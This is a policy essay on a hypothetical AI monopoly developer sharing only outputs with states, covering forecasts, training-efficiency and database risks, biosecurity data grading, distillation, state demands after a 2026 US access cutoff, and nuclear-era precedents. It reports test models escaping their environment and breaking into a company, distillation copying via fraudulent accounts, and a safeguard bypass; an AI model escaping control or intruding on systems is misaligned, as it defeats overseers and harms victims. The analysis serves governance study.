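The developer could try to be fair by publishing each forecast to all states at the same moment, as statistical offices do with economic figures, so that no state could profit from being the only one to know. This works well for storms and floods, because those forecasts are just as useful when everyone has them. Grain price forecasts would lose most of their trading value, though they would still give importers an earlier warning that they need to save or plant more. Rich states would still have some advantage, because they can act on the news faster and have the money to buy grain.

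Equal publication makes the bond problem worse. A finance ministry that privately learned of a 10% risk of default could cut spending or negotiate with its lenders before they became alarmed, but a public forecast reaches the lenders at the same time as the ministry. The developer might give the ministry a few weeks' notice, but then some officials would have information that bond traders would pay a lot for.

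Publishing forecasts also can't protect a government's plans, because a published answer usually gives away the question. The developer could avoid this by forecasting a fixed list of subjects for every country on a fixed schedule, so that nobody could infer anything from which forecasts appeared. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already does something similar on a small scale, publishing AI forecasts of political events beside those of experts. But a fixed list would leave out most questions about a particular government's choices.

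Publishing the mobilisation forecast would defeat its purpose. If both countries read that the neighbour will probably back down, the neighbour has a strong reason to show that it won't. A government that wanted such advice would have to rely on its own analysts, perhaps helped by a weaker AI. That help could be considerable if the treaty let states keep models as good as those of 2026, since one man in Texas has already used such models to build a tournament winner.

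## Outputs that help others rebuild the AI

The monopoly developer could share something harmless and still lose its monopoly. A cheaper way to train AI models can't hurt anyone by itself, but it may let other people build the models that the treaty forbids. They could also train models on a large scientific database the developer shares, or on a large enough collection of written answers.

### Research results about AI

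Even safety research could help others rebuild the AI. Researchers call present AI models black boxes because nobody can fully follow their internal calculations. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might make AI safer by finding ways to get the same abilities from a smaller black box. If MAGIC published such a technique, someone could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research thoroughly before showing it to other researchers, including those from member states.

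In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that the most worrying AI capability is doing AI research, including chip design. He expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate this research. Easily controlled systems could then quickly give way to superintelligence, and a developer with a small lead could gain a decisive advantage. He would limit the monopoly to training runs that both exceed a computing threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate this research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

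MacAskill is writing about AI systems, but his reasoning also applies to what they discover. If the developer's AI can do AI research, a state that receives the findings gets much of the benefit of automated research without having the AI itself.

### A method that is ten times as efficient

Suppose the treaty forbids outsiders to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the limit suggested in the MAGIC proposal. If the developer then publishes a training method that needs only a tenth as many operations for the same result, any company can stay within the treaty and still build a model that would previously have taken 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit.

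The treaty's members could respond by lowering the limit to 10²³. This would restore the old ceiling in law, but violations would be harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which would make a secret project impractical. With the new method, the same 16 chips would reach the old ceiling in 73 days. To make a secret project take two years again, inspectors would have to keep track of anyone with two chips.

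The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a sudden tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a partial precedent. By one estimate, it cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2.

The developer would benefit from the new method too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an *access effect* from a *performance effect* in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get more from the same budget, so whoever has the most computing power usually stays ahead.

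But being ahead only protects people if a better model can defend against a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think this might be possible in computer security, where the leader could find software flaws before others exploit them, though they warn that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biotechnology.

A method that saves the developer 90% of its computing may save other people less. Researchers had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the important innovations on small models, added estimates from other research, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that help more in bigger training runs. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient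 as an older design at reaching modest performance, but 29 times as efficient at reaching better performance.

This is somewhat reassuring about people with a few hidden chips, but less so about companies that train just below a limit of 10²⁴, far above the scale of the experiments. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only about 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate to bigger runs. A reviewer should therefore test a new method at the sizes that outsiders can use, openly or in secret, because tests at the developer's own scale could give the wrong answer.

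Other discoveries could weaken the treaty by making violations easier to hide. A way to spread training across many small sites could let a state avoid the large data centres that inspectors watch. More efficient chips would reduce the electricity use that inspectors might notice. An easier way to manufacture chips could create a supply that nobody tracks.

Some of these discoveries wouldn't look like AI research. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so a mathematical proof that contained a much faster practical way to multiply them would make AI cheaper. A chemist might ask for a better light-sensitive coating and receive one that makes advanced chips easier to produce. The developer would have to check every output for such effects, whatever its subject.

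### Databases as training data

Other people have already trained many models on AlphaFold's predictions. *Out of Many, One* (2024) describes Genie 2, a model that designs new proteins. Its developers thought the structures found by experiment covered too narrow a range of shapes, so they trained it on structures from the AlphaFold database. They took one representative from each group of similar structures and kept those with up to 256 amino acids and a confidence score above 80. This left 588,570 structures out of about 214 million.

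DeepMind argued that AlphaFold was safe, partly because it doesn't design new proteins, but its outputs helped other people build a model that does. A reviewer who asked only whether a database would let someone copy the original model would miss this.

Genie 2's developers used less than 0.3% of the database, so withholding most of it would have made little difference. Their work would have been harder without the confidence scores, but biologists need those scores to know which predictions to trust.

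The datasets have grown since then. According to *Proteina* (2025), most models that generate protein structures had been trained on around 20,000 natural examples, whereas Proteina's developers assembled 21 million synthetic ones. *Enhancing efficiency of protein language models with minimal wet-lab data* reports that SaProt, which learns from both the sequences and the shapes of proteins, was trained on around 40 million AlphaFold 2 predictions. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts a protein's shape and then answers questions about it. The model was trained on experimental structures and on AlphaFold predictions that scored at least 70.

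A model's weights still give people more training data than a database of its predictions does. *SeedFold* (2025) describes another structure predictor, trained on 26.5 million structures, 147 times as many as in its experimental data. Of these, 3.3 million came from the AlphaFold database. The developers produced the other 23 million or so by running AlphaFold 2's published weights on the proteins of microbes from the environment. If DeepMind had shared only the database, they would have had to do without about 87% of their data or find another model to produce it. The 87% figure doesn't show how much worse SeedFold would have been, since the extra structures may have improved it less than the earlier ones.

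These models are narrow scientific systems, which MAGIC's treaty would allow, so none of them would break a monopoly on general-purpose AI. A database of difficult programming tasks with good solutions would threaten the monopoly more, because programming is a large part of building AI. The danger from biological databases is instead that even a narrow model could help someone design a worse pathogen.

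### Grading biological data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose grading data by what an AI model could learn from it. They define five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants. Level 2 concerns properties that could make a virus more dangerous to animals, level 3 concerns properties that could make one more dangerous to people, and level 4 concerns variants worse than those in nature.

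The conditions for using the data would become stricter at each level. At level 1, the data's owner would log who used it and watch for suspicious behaviour. Higher levels would add identity checks, approval of each use, and eventually advance screening.

Level 1 includes viral protein structures predicted by a model as well as those from experiments, so the rules would apply to the outputs of an AI system. They would cover only new data. This is a serious limitation today, when so much data is already public, but it would matter less for a monopoly developer about to produce a great deal of data that nobody else had.

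For sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend *trusted research environments*. Scientists send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. If a scientist trains a model there on the most hazardous data, the weights have to stay inside. This is output-only sharing on a small scale, where the recipient is a scientist instead of a state.

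AI developers can also leave sensitive data out of a model's training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect organisms with complex cells from the genomes it learned from, but in later tests, further training on some of the missing data restored part of the lost ability. Once a model's weights are released, such an exclusion protects people only while the missing data is hard to get, which is a reason to control the data as well as the models.

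It is unclear how well the levels match the real risks. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data, which would make detailed measurements of a virus's behaviour more dangerous than its sequence. They acknowledge that the levels would need revision if models could learn enough from large amounts of simpler data. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also considers it an open question how much data the controls must cover, but she prefers several levels of access to an all-or-nothing rule. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to AI tools, with conditions that depend on each tool's risk.

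Controls on data could also slow honest scientists in an emergency. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about the early days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak, but scientists may need the data most in the first weeks, before anyone knows whether the outbreak will be significant.

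### Learning from written answers

AI companies commonly use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation without permission to copy abilities from its model Claude. Anthropic says they made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. These are a competitor's claims, and the announcement doesn't measure how much the laboratories' models improved.

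If the figures are roughly right, a slow request service would be a poor source of training data. If 190 states each made fifty requests a year, the developer would need almost 1,700 years to give 16 million answers. If each state made fifty requests a day, the developer would give about 3.5 million answers a year, slightly more than the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

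A model also learns less from a finished result than from an open-ended answer. Suppose the developer's AI spends a week designing an industrial catalyst and sends only the formula. A model trained on that formula learns that this substance suits this request, but not which candidates the AI rejected out of hundreds, why it rejected them, or how it found a mistake on the third day. Nor can the method be worked out from the formula, since many methods could have led to it. An open-ended answer can show the steps, and someone who chooses the next question can focus on whatever their own model still does badly. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, presumably because a model can learn more from the reasoning than from the answers alone.

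The protection is weaker for some kinds of results. AlphaFold's structures contain no reasoning, but they are good training data because they provide millions of answers to the same kind of question. Hard problems with reliable answers can also be useful for training without explanations. An AI company can have its model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that reach the known answer, so the model develops its own method.

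The developer also can't publish a mathematical proof without publishing its reasoning. The explanations that mathematicians found missing from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would probably also have been the best training data.

### Safety research and a narrow exclusion

The developer could avoid many of these problems by publishing nothing about how to build AI, but it would then withhold safety methods that outsiders need. Existing models would remain after a treaty took effect, and some already exceed the proposed limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. The weights of both are public. People who run such models would still need ways to detect deception, prevent misuse and stop thieves from taking control of them.

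Secrecy might also slow safety research inside the monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and suppressing this research could be inefficient, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress.

A narrower rule is possible. The draft treaty restricts four kinds of AI research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
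- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials and climate modelling, as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities. It doesn't provide for a monopoly developer, but such a developer could use the draft's list to decide what to withhold. To cover databases and distillation, the list would have to include the more hazardous levels of biological data and large collections of worked reasoning. The developer could then publish tests for dangerous abilities, methods for monitoring a model's behaviour, and advice on protecting weights from theft.

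The exclusion would still deprive countries with large electronics industries of improvements they wanted for ordinary products, because phone chips and AI chips are made partly with the same processes.

Some safety methods also make models more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less likely to give harmful ones, but this training also helped turn language models into popular commercial assistants. The developer could train models with and without such a method and measure how much computing it saves. The treaty might allow publication if the saving was below, say, 10%. But twenty-five successive methods that each saved 9% would together cut the necessary computing by about 90%, so the limit would have to apply to the combined saving from all published methods.

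If a method failed this test, the developer could still use it for others. A company could submit its model, and the developer would report any dangerous behaviour it found without revealing the method. The company would have to trust the report and show its model to a body that forbids it to build a better one.

The developer could abuse the exclusion by claiming that almost any result it wanted to keep would help others build AI, so states would need some protection. Bloomfield and colleagues want decisions about biological data to follow clear written rules and a guaranteed timetable, with a right of appeal to an independent body. The same arrangement could work for AI research, but anyone hearing an appeal would have to study the method and would then know how to use it.

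## Would states accept outputs alone? The argument and its premises

A developer could share everything it safely could and still fail to get its treaty, because states might think results without the AI a poor return for giving up their own. The argument that they would accept has four premises:

1. States want the goods that advanced AI yields, such as medicines, growth and protection from attack.
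2. Outputs deliver those goods.
3. The developer will work on what recipients need.
4. States don't value the capability for its own sake.

If all four premises are true, a state that receives outputs gets everything it wanted from AI and has no reason to hold out for the models. A treaty could make up for some weakness in the first three by adding money or accepting more requests. But if the fourth is false, more outputs won't help. The premises can also be true of some states and false of others, and the treaty depends on some states much more than others.

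### Wanting the goods and wanting to be ahead

The first premise seems to hold for most governments. Dennis and colleagues point out that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and that only 17% of the targets behind the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track for 2030. A government with those problems would want a cure for tuberculosis or a hardier crop no matter who developed it.

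However, some of what governments want from AI, such as military strength and an industrial lead, is valuable because other countries lack it. Equal sharing removes that advantage. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that states that avoid foreign AI so as not to depend on it will fall behind the leading AI states in economic productivity, science and military operations.

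A monopoly would reduce this fear, since a state's rivals would have to stop too. A state that only wants to avoid falling behind can accept that, but one that wants to stay ahead can't, and the treaty needs the states that want to stay ahead. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. An American government would see a shared catalogue as a list of discoveries that American companies might have made anyway, but that China would receive at the same time. The treaty could still protect the United States from other people's dangerous AI, but that benefit comes from everyone stopping and would be the same if the developer shared nothing.

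### Goods that don't fit in a catalogue

The best argument for the second premise is that one discovery can benefit every state at once, whereas $1 billion in cash split among 190 states would give each about $5 million. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may prefer money to goods of equal value because they can spend it on anything, but a useful discovery could easily be worth more than $5 million to most countries.

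Many outputs are of little use to a country that lacks the laboratories, trials, factories and trained people to use them. The developer could partly solve this by supplying finished goods, but that would cost much more.

Another problem is that much of AI's value comes from work on individual cases. A tutor has to respond to the mistake a pupil has just made, and a tax office needs someone to check this year's returns. The developer can't produce these answers in advance, and a service that produced them on demand would be a form of supervised access.

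If the treaty let states keep models about as good as those of 2026, they could still use those models for such work. Output-only sharing would then have to make up only for the gap between those models and the developer's. That gap would be small at first, but if the developer's AI eventually became able to do most people's jobs, shared discoveries would make up for less and less of it.

States might not miss everything they give up by accepting outputs alone. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI could take away the advantage that many poorer countries have in labour-intensive industries. A government whose voters sew clothes for export may welcome a universal ban on using AI that can run a whole clothing factory.

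### Who sets the developer's agenda

The best argument for the third premise is that an international developer wouldn't have shareholders, so it could work on a disease that affects only poor people without worrying about lost revenue. It would also need its members' support, and could lose it by ignoring them.

But somebody has to decide how to divide the developer's computing time. The states that fund the developer will expect it to solve their problems first, and the scientists who run it may prefer problems they find interesting. Unlike a customer of an ordinary company, a state neglected by a monopoly has no other supplier to turn to.

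Past benefit sharing gives some grounds for pessimism. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) say that genetic resources from the Global Majority (the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America where most people live) have supported research in richer countries. They say the Global Majority has usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products, in exchange.

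One remedy is to give every state a quota of commissioned outputs. Suppose the developer can answer 9,500 requests a year, or fifty for each of 190 states. Dennis and colleagues ask whether shares of AI's benefits should be equal, depend on population or favour the least developed states, and leave the question open. For requests, the choice makes an enormous difference to very large and very small countries:

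| Requests a year | India (1.46 billion people) | A country of 50 million | Tuvalu (about 10,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| By population | about 1,690 | 58 | 0 |
| Half equal, half by population | about 870 | 54 | 25 |

The mixed rule, which MacAskill would use to divide his project's equity among non-members, seems the easiest to defend. It guarantees tiny states a share without limiting India to the same amount.

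Counting requests doesn't work well, though, because they vary widely in size. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might take more computing than ten thousand irrigation plans. The treaty could ration computing time instead, but the developer would then have to estimate how much time each request needs. It could discourage an unwelcome request by giving a high estimate.

The developer could also meet the quota without trying very hard. If it reports that it couldn't find a vaccine for a cattle disease, the state that asked can't tell whether the problem was too hard or the AI worked on it for only an hour. Independent auditors would need to see how much computing went into each request and compare it with how much the developer uses for its own projects.

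States with few scientists would find it harder to ask good questions. The developer could lend them experts, but those experts would then influence what the states asked for. Some poor states might prefer to sell their requests to a drug company. They might profit from the sale, but the reviewers would no longer know who really wanted the answer or why. Pooling requests is safer because the reviewers would know every state involved. For example, ten states with the same cattle disease could combine their allowances and make a joint request.

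Even a good quota guarantees each state only a minimum. If commissions take up a tenth of the developer's computing, whoever controls the developer still decides how to use the other nine-tenths. A quota could therefore make the third premise true enough for a state with a few urgent problems, but a state that cares about the direction of research would want a say in the rest.

### Self-determination and dependence

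Cost supports the fourth premise. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the most expensive AI training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster about $20.6 billion. Few countries could keep paying for that. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, said he wouldn't want his government to spend tens of billions of dollars on it because the money has far better uses. If governments care only about results, they should be happy for someone else to pay.

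States want technological self-determination, which counts against the premise. Dennis and colleagues fear that countries without advanced AI will be unable to shape or regulate the foreign systems their citizens use, and that the leading AI states will extract concessions, as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure do now. A recipient that had planned on receiving the benefits could also end up worse off if the promise were broken than if it had never been made.

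They also warn against attaching strict conditions to shared benefits, and one of their examples is a restriction on developing competing AI models. In most benefit-sharing schemes, negotiators could drop such a condition if recipients objected, but they can't under a monopoly because the purpose of the treaty is to stop others from developing competing models.

A defender of the fourth premise could reply that these states want capability only as insurance, in case someone cuts them off. Outputs provide some of that insurance, since nobody can take back a vaccine design or a database that a country has already downloaded. But old outputs won't help much with a new virus, so a state that gives up the capability still gives up some security.

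The loss is greatest for a state that already has an advanced AI programme. Justen thinks such a state may ask for power-sharing as well as benefits, for instance a say in how to develop and use the most advanced models. A bigger catalogue of outputs would not meet that demand.

### What governments asked for in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence about these demands comes from June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most advanced AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow 2026) reports that Anthropic released them on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to let any foreign national use them without a licence. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the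 letter gave no basis for the restriction.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that the company believed the government had acted because someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the order on 1 July.

Early corporate testers such as Cisco kept their access to the preview version of Mythos after the shutdown, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

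European officials responded by asking for both cooperation and independence. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, who called Europe a trusted partner and said it needed to cooperate with others on powerful new models. She also said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, and urged the quick adoption of measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Benjamin Haddad, the French minister for Europe, said Europe must not remain an open market that relies on technology others design, finance and control.

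India's response was similar. A senior official said India would raise the loss of access through diplomatic channels (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). The government was already seeking a much larger budget for Indian models. It also began working on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, to limit the harm from any future restrictions (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*).

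None of these officials asked for outputs. That is only weak evidence against output-only sharing, because nobody had offered it and no treaty stopped their rivals from building advanced AI. They were also speaking just after losing something, when it is easy for a politician to call for national technology. How much they later spend on it will be better evidence.

They asked to have the use of the models back, which suggests that they cared about what AI could do for them. They also wanted to make sure that no foreign government could do the same thing again. A monopoly developer that shared only outputs would partly meet the first demand but would struggle to meet the second.

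Researchers disagree about how much independence Europe needs. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that European models could compete, and he would instead secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy says digital sovereignty requires only the ability to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, not self-sufficiency. By Holz's standard, a database on a country's own computers is better than access to a foreign model, but a request service that the developer can stop is no better than that access.

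Some countries could hold out for more than outputs. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* recommends that middle powers use their control over parts of the supply chain to bargain together for access to the most advanced models. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines for producing chips, and South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need. A monopoly developer would depend on the same suppliers. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use the size of its market to demand both advanced AI and the means to develop it locally.

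Abecassis and colleagues would go further and have middle powers build advanced models together. Members would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models and help govern the project, perhaps with licensing rights that depended on how much they contributed. The partnership might share research findings as well as the models. Most of the group work at universities and research institutes, so their blueprint shows what some well-informed people think these countries need, and it doesn't bind any government.

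Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, give a different reason for wanting more than outputs. They point to July 2026, when OpenAI found that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic found three similar cases among its own tests. A country like Sweden could have had perfect access to these models and still been unable to affect how the companies trained or tested them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that a country needs a say in training, oversight and the pace of development, and should get it by helping to build models in a multinational partnership.

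The same argument counts against offering outputs alone. A government that worries about an AI escaping won't worry less because the AI designs good vaccines. But the argument doesn't show that each country needs a model. If the danger comes from how people train and test advanced AI, a seat on the board of the only developer might do more for Sweden's safety than a share in one of several competing projects.

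### Living by another's goodwill

Everything so far treats dependence as a risk that someone will withdraw the benefits. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks it is a loss even if nobody ever does. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not they use that power. An enslaved person with a kind master may go years without interference, but still depends on the master's permission and has good reason to flatter him and avoid giving offence.

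A state that depends on the monopoly developer could be in a similar position. Its health ministry might receive excellent outputs for fifty years while its diplomats took care never to criticise the developer's biggest funder. Counting interruptions in supply would not reveal this loss of freedom. *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, an opinion article in Mint, makes this kind of complaint about the June shutdown. It objects that Indian institutions had to change their plans because of an order from a government they didn't answer to.

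It's less clear that states have the same claim to independence as people. If domination is bad because of what it does to people, a state's independence matters mainly for what it does for its citizens, and a dictator's independence may do nothing for them. States also depend on foreigners for medicines, fuel and chips without much complaint, but they can usually change suppliers, which limits any one supplier's power over them. An AI monopoly would, by design, leave them no other supplier.

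The developer could answer Pettit's objection by giving states a vote. Pettit doesn't count interference as domination if the people it affects share control over it, and members could share control of the developer without seeing the model weights. They could vote on the research agenda, when to train a more powerful model, and whether to stop. They would need to see the safety evidence to vote well, but they could read test reports without getting the model itself.

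The rules matter more than having a vote. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, so if a simple majority decided everything, the other members would still depend on its goodwill. If cutting off a member required two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need allies with almost 15% of the votes. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests make it harder for a project to withhold its technology from everyone else. A member facing a cut-off could also have the right to appeal to an independent court. Pettit considers the ability to contest decisions very important, and a small state would probably gain more from that than from one vote in 190.

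All of this depends on states believing that the developer will keep its promises. They will find that much harder to believe if its AI grows so powerful that nobody could punish the developer for breaking its word.

A vote would also give states a share of control in addition to the outputs, and that control might be what persuaded them to join. They would still lose their own models, but so would everyone else, and they would have some say over the one set that remained.

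### One country compares three offers

Suppose a country of 50 million people has a vaccine factory and several good universities, but no advanced AI of its own. A local virus threatens its cassava crop, and its hospitals and banks run a lot of old software. It can keep using AI about as good as that of 2026. In addition, it is considering a public catalogue, the same catalogue plus fifty requests a year, or supervised access to the developer's model.

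The catalogue would include new drugs and better weather forecasts, because other countries want them too, but probably not a cassava plant that resists the local virus, since few other countries need one.

The country could use its quota to ask for genetic changes that might make the plant resistant. A three-week wait for the answer would hardly matter, because testing each new plant takes a whole growing season. In five years the country could try five rounds of designs and use only five of its 250 requests. A slow request service works well whenever the slowest step is in a field or laboratory.

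Sharing only outputs works badly for software repairs. A programmer whose repair has just broken a hospital's booking system needs another answer the same day. The head of an Indian cybersecurity company told Das and Aryan that if firms lost Mythos, they would go back to taking weeks to fix flaws instead of hours. He sells security services and may be exaggerating, but access to a model is clearly better for this kind of work.

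The table gives invented values, in millions of dollars a year. If the developer cuts off the supply, the country keeps everything it has already received from the catalogue and its requests. If the country had access to the AI instead, it would lose the service and have to pay for emergency replacements, because its hospitals and banks would have come to rely on it.

| Offer | A normal year | A year without supply | Average if cut off 5% of the time |
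|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 200 | 160 | 198 |
| Catalogue and quota | 500 | 300 | 490 |
| Supervised access | 800 | −1,200 | 700 |

The June 2026 shutdown lasted 19 days, or about 5% of a year. If the country expects to be cut off that often, access is still the best offer. The quota becomes better only if the country expects to be cut off more than a sixth of the time. So the risk of interruption alone wouldn't make this country prefer outputs.

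Coercion might make the quota a better choice for the country than using the model. If a powerful member of the developer can threaten to end the country's access, it could demand concessions worth up to about $210 million a year before the country would do better to switch to the quota. If the catalogue were the only alternative, that limit would be about $500 million. The right to make requests would therefore protect the country even in years when it used the model instead.

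The developer may decide that access is too dangerous to offer anyone. The country would then have to join the treaty for the catalogue and quota or stay outside it. It couldn't build advanced AI by itself, and the foreign companies that might have sold it access would have had to stop. It would probably sign, particularly if membership came with a vote. South Korea or the Netherlands could refuse until the terms improved, because the developer needs what they make. The United States and China would compare every row of the table with the value of the models they already have.

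## What states did when offered a product without the means to make it

Governments have faced smaller versions of this choice since the 1940s, when countries with a powerful technology began offering others its products while keeping the means to make them. Five of these offers were for radioactive materials, nuclear explosions, reactor fuel, satellite signals and vaccines. Most didn't require the recipient to give anything up, so they are better evidence of whether states will use such a product than of what states will give up for it.

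### Radioisotopes without reactors

A *radioisotope* is an unstable form of a chemical element that gives off radiation as it decays. Doctors treat thyroid disease with radioactive iodine, and biologists can trace radioactive phosphorus through a living body. Before the Second World War, physicists could make only tiny amounts of radioisotopes, but the reactors the United States built for its atomic bomb project could make far more.

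Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government could not share nuclear information or export the materials used in bombs, but it could distribute the by-products of its reactors. American laboratories received their first shipment that August, while foreign ones waited another year. *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009) describes the resentment this caused. An American scientist who attended two congresses in Europe was amazed to hear biologists compare his country's scientific policy with that of Soviet Russia.

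By mid-1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the reactors, had 96 unfilled foreign requests for isotopes, 73 of them for medical research or treatment. Its commissioners voted four to one to allow exports. The majority thought that refusing would give unfriendly countries a propaganda weapon, and they wanted to act before Canada or Britain did. The agency also saw a chance to gather intelligence, since the applications would show which foreign scientists were doing harmless work. The dissenter, Lewis Strauss, didn't believe any safeguards would stop other countries from using the isotopes to military advantage.

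The AEC's provisional list had 28 radioisotopes, chosen mainly for medicine and biology, none of which could directly help anyone build a bomb. The State Department had to approve each buyer's country. Buyers also had to report their results every six months, use the isotopes only for their stated purpose, and let qualified scientists of any nation visit their laboratories.

Many countries accepted the isotopes. The AEC sent 356 shipments abroad by the end of 1948, about a third of them to Sweden and England, and roughly 90% of the uses were in medical treatment or physiology. But in 1949 it sent a small amount of radioactive iron to a Norwegian military laboratory that was studying heat-resistant steel. Because such steel might be used in jet engines, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the agency of breaking its own rules. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer told Congress that isotopes were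 no more useful for developing atomic weapons than a shovel.

The exports don't seem to have reduced anyone's interest in reactors. Canada and Britain built their own and began selling isotopes too, and Norway started a reactor in 1951. Within a year of Britain's first exports, its Harwell laboratory was shipping more abroad than the Americans. Prices were about the same, so Creager attributes the lost customers largely to the AEC's diplomatic controls, though shipping costs mattered too. The AEC extended its exports to industrial uses in 1951. According to Physics Today's *Radioactive Isotopes*, buyers by then had to report only when asked or at least once a year. A few years later the United States was helping other countries build reactors that could produce isotopes.

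### Peaceful explosions on request

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. This was awkward for the diplomats negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because the same devices could be used as weapons. Gilinsky (2024) explains in *More on nuclear treaties* that countries without nuclear weapons feared being left out of an important technology and insisted that the treaty guarantee them its benefits.

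Non-nuclear states got their guarantee in Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised them any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without discrimination, at the lowest possible price and with no charge for research. The countries that already had nuclear weapons would keep control of the devices, so other governments could commission an explosion without ever having the bomb.

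No government asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the product. The IAEA, which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects it for signs of weapons work, set up a unit in 1975 to handle requests. An advisory group met until 1977 and drafted four possible legal forms for the agreements that Article V required. IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995) reports a single mission, in 1976, to Egypt's Qattara Depression. Engineers had long wanted to flood this desert basin, which lies below sea level, with Mediterranean water to generate electricity. The mission didn't lead to a request.

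The main reason was probably that the explosions weren't worth having. In 1985 the treaty's members noted that nobody had yet demonstrated any benefits. The United States had already ended its programme in 1975, according to World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was also an obstacle. Corden (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, points out that it prohibited even underground explosions if they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's own territory, and an explosion big enough to dig a canal could easily do that.

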